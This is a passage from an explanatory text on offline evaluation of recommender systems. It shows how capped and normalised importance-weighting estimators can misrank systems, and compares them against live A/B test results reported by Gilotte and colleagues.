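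Dividing by the total capped weight is the simplest correction, but it can reverse a comparison. In their example, 10% of customers are registered and produce a reward of 10 each under the current system, while the others produce 1. The new system raises the first figure to 12 and leaves the second unchanged, so the average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. Suppose capping removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others. The normalised estimate for the new system is then

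$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 1}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} = 1.79,$$

and the new system appears worse than the old one. Normalising within each group before averaging gives the correct 2.1. The researchers tested a version that groups users by predicted reward and another that makes a separate correction for each recommendation opportunity.

In the table, precision is the share of predicted improvements that the live test confirmed, and the last column is the share of real improvements that the offline estimate missed.

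| Estimator | Correlation with live result | Precision | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | −0.15 | 0.28 | 64% |
| Capped and normalised | 0.24 | 0.47 | 33% |
| Normalised by group | 0.36 | 0.53 | 28% |
| Corrected for each opportunity | 0.49 | 0.56 | 16% |

Even the best estimator predicted live results only moderately well, and 44% of the improvements it predicted did not appear in the live test. Some of those may have been real but too small for the test to detect. The ordering of the estimators is informative, but with 39 tests the individual figures are uncertain. For example, the true correlation for plain capped weights could easily be zero or slightly positive.

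The poor result for capped weights also shows that a safe estimate can rank systems poorly. Capping suits a lower bound, but it reduces weights most for recommendations that the new system makes much more often than the old one, which are usually the changes that should bring the improvement. Gilotte and colleagues did not test full lower bounds, but a bound based on a capped estimate would miss at least as many improvements.

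These predictions used logs from the same weeks as the live results, so changes in users or products affected both. The predicted and live figures also subtract the same average for the current system, so a chance error in that average could make them agree more closely than they should. Predictions made before the test, from older logs, might therefore do worse.

Gilotte and colleagues consider missed improvements much worse than false alarms. If a poor system passes the offline check, the company loses money only until the A/B test ends, but a good system that fails the check may never reach users. This reasoning depends on having a live test that quickly reveals mistakes, which a hospital relying on an offline estimate alone would not have.
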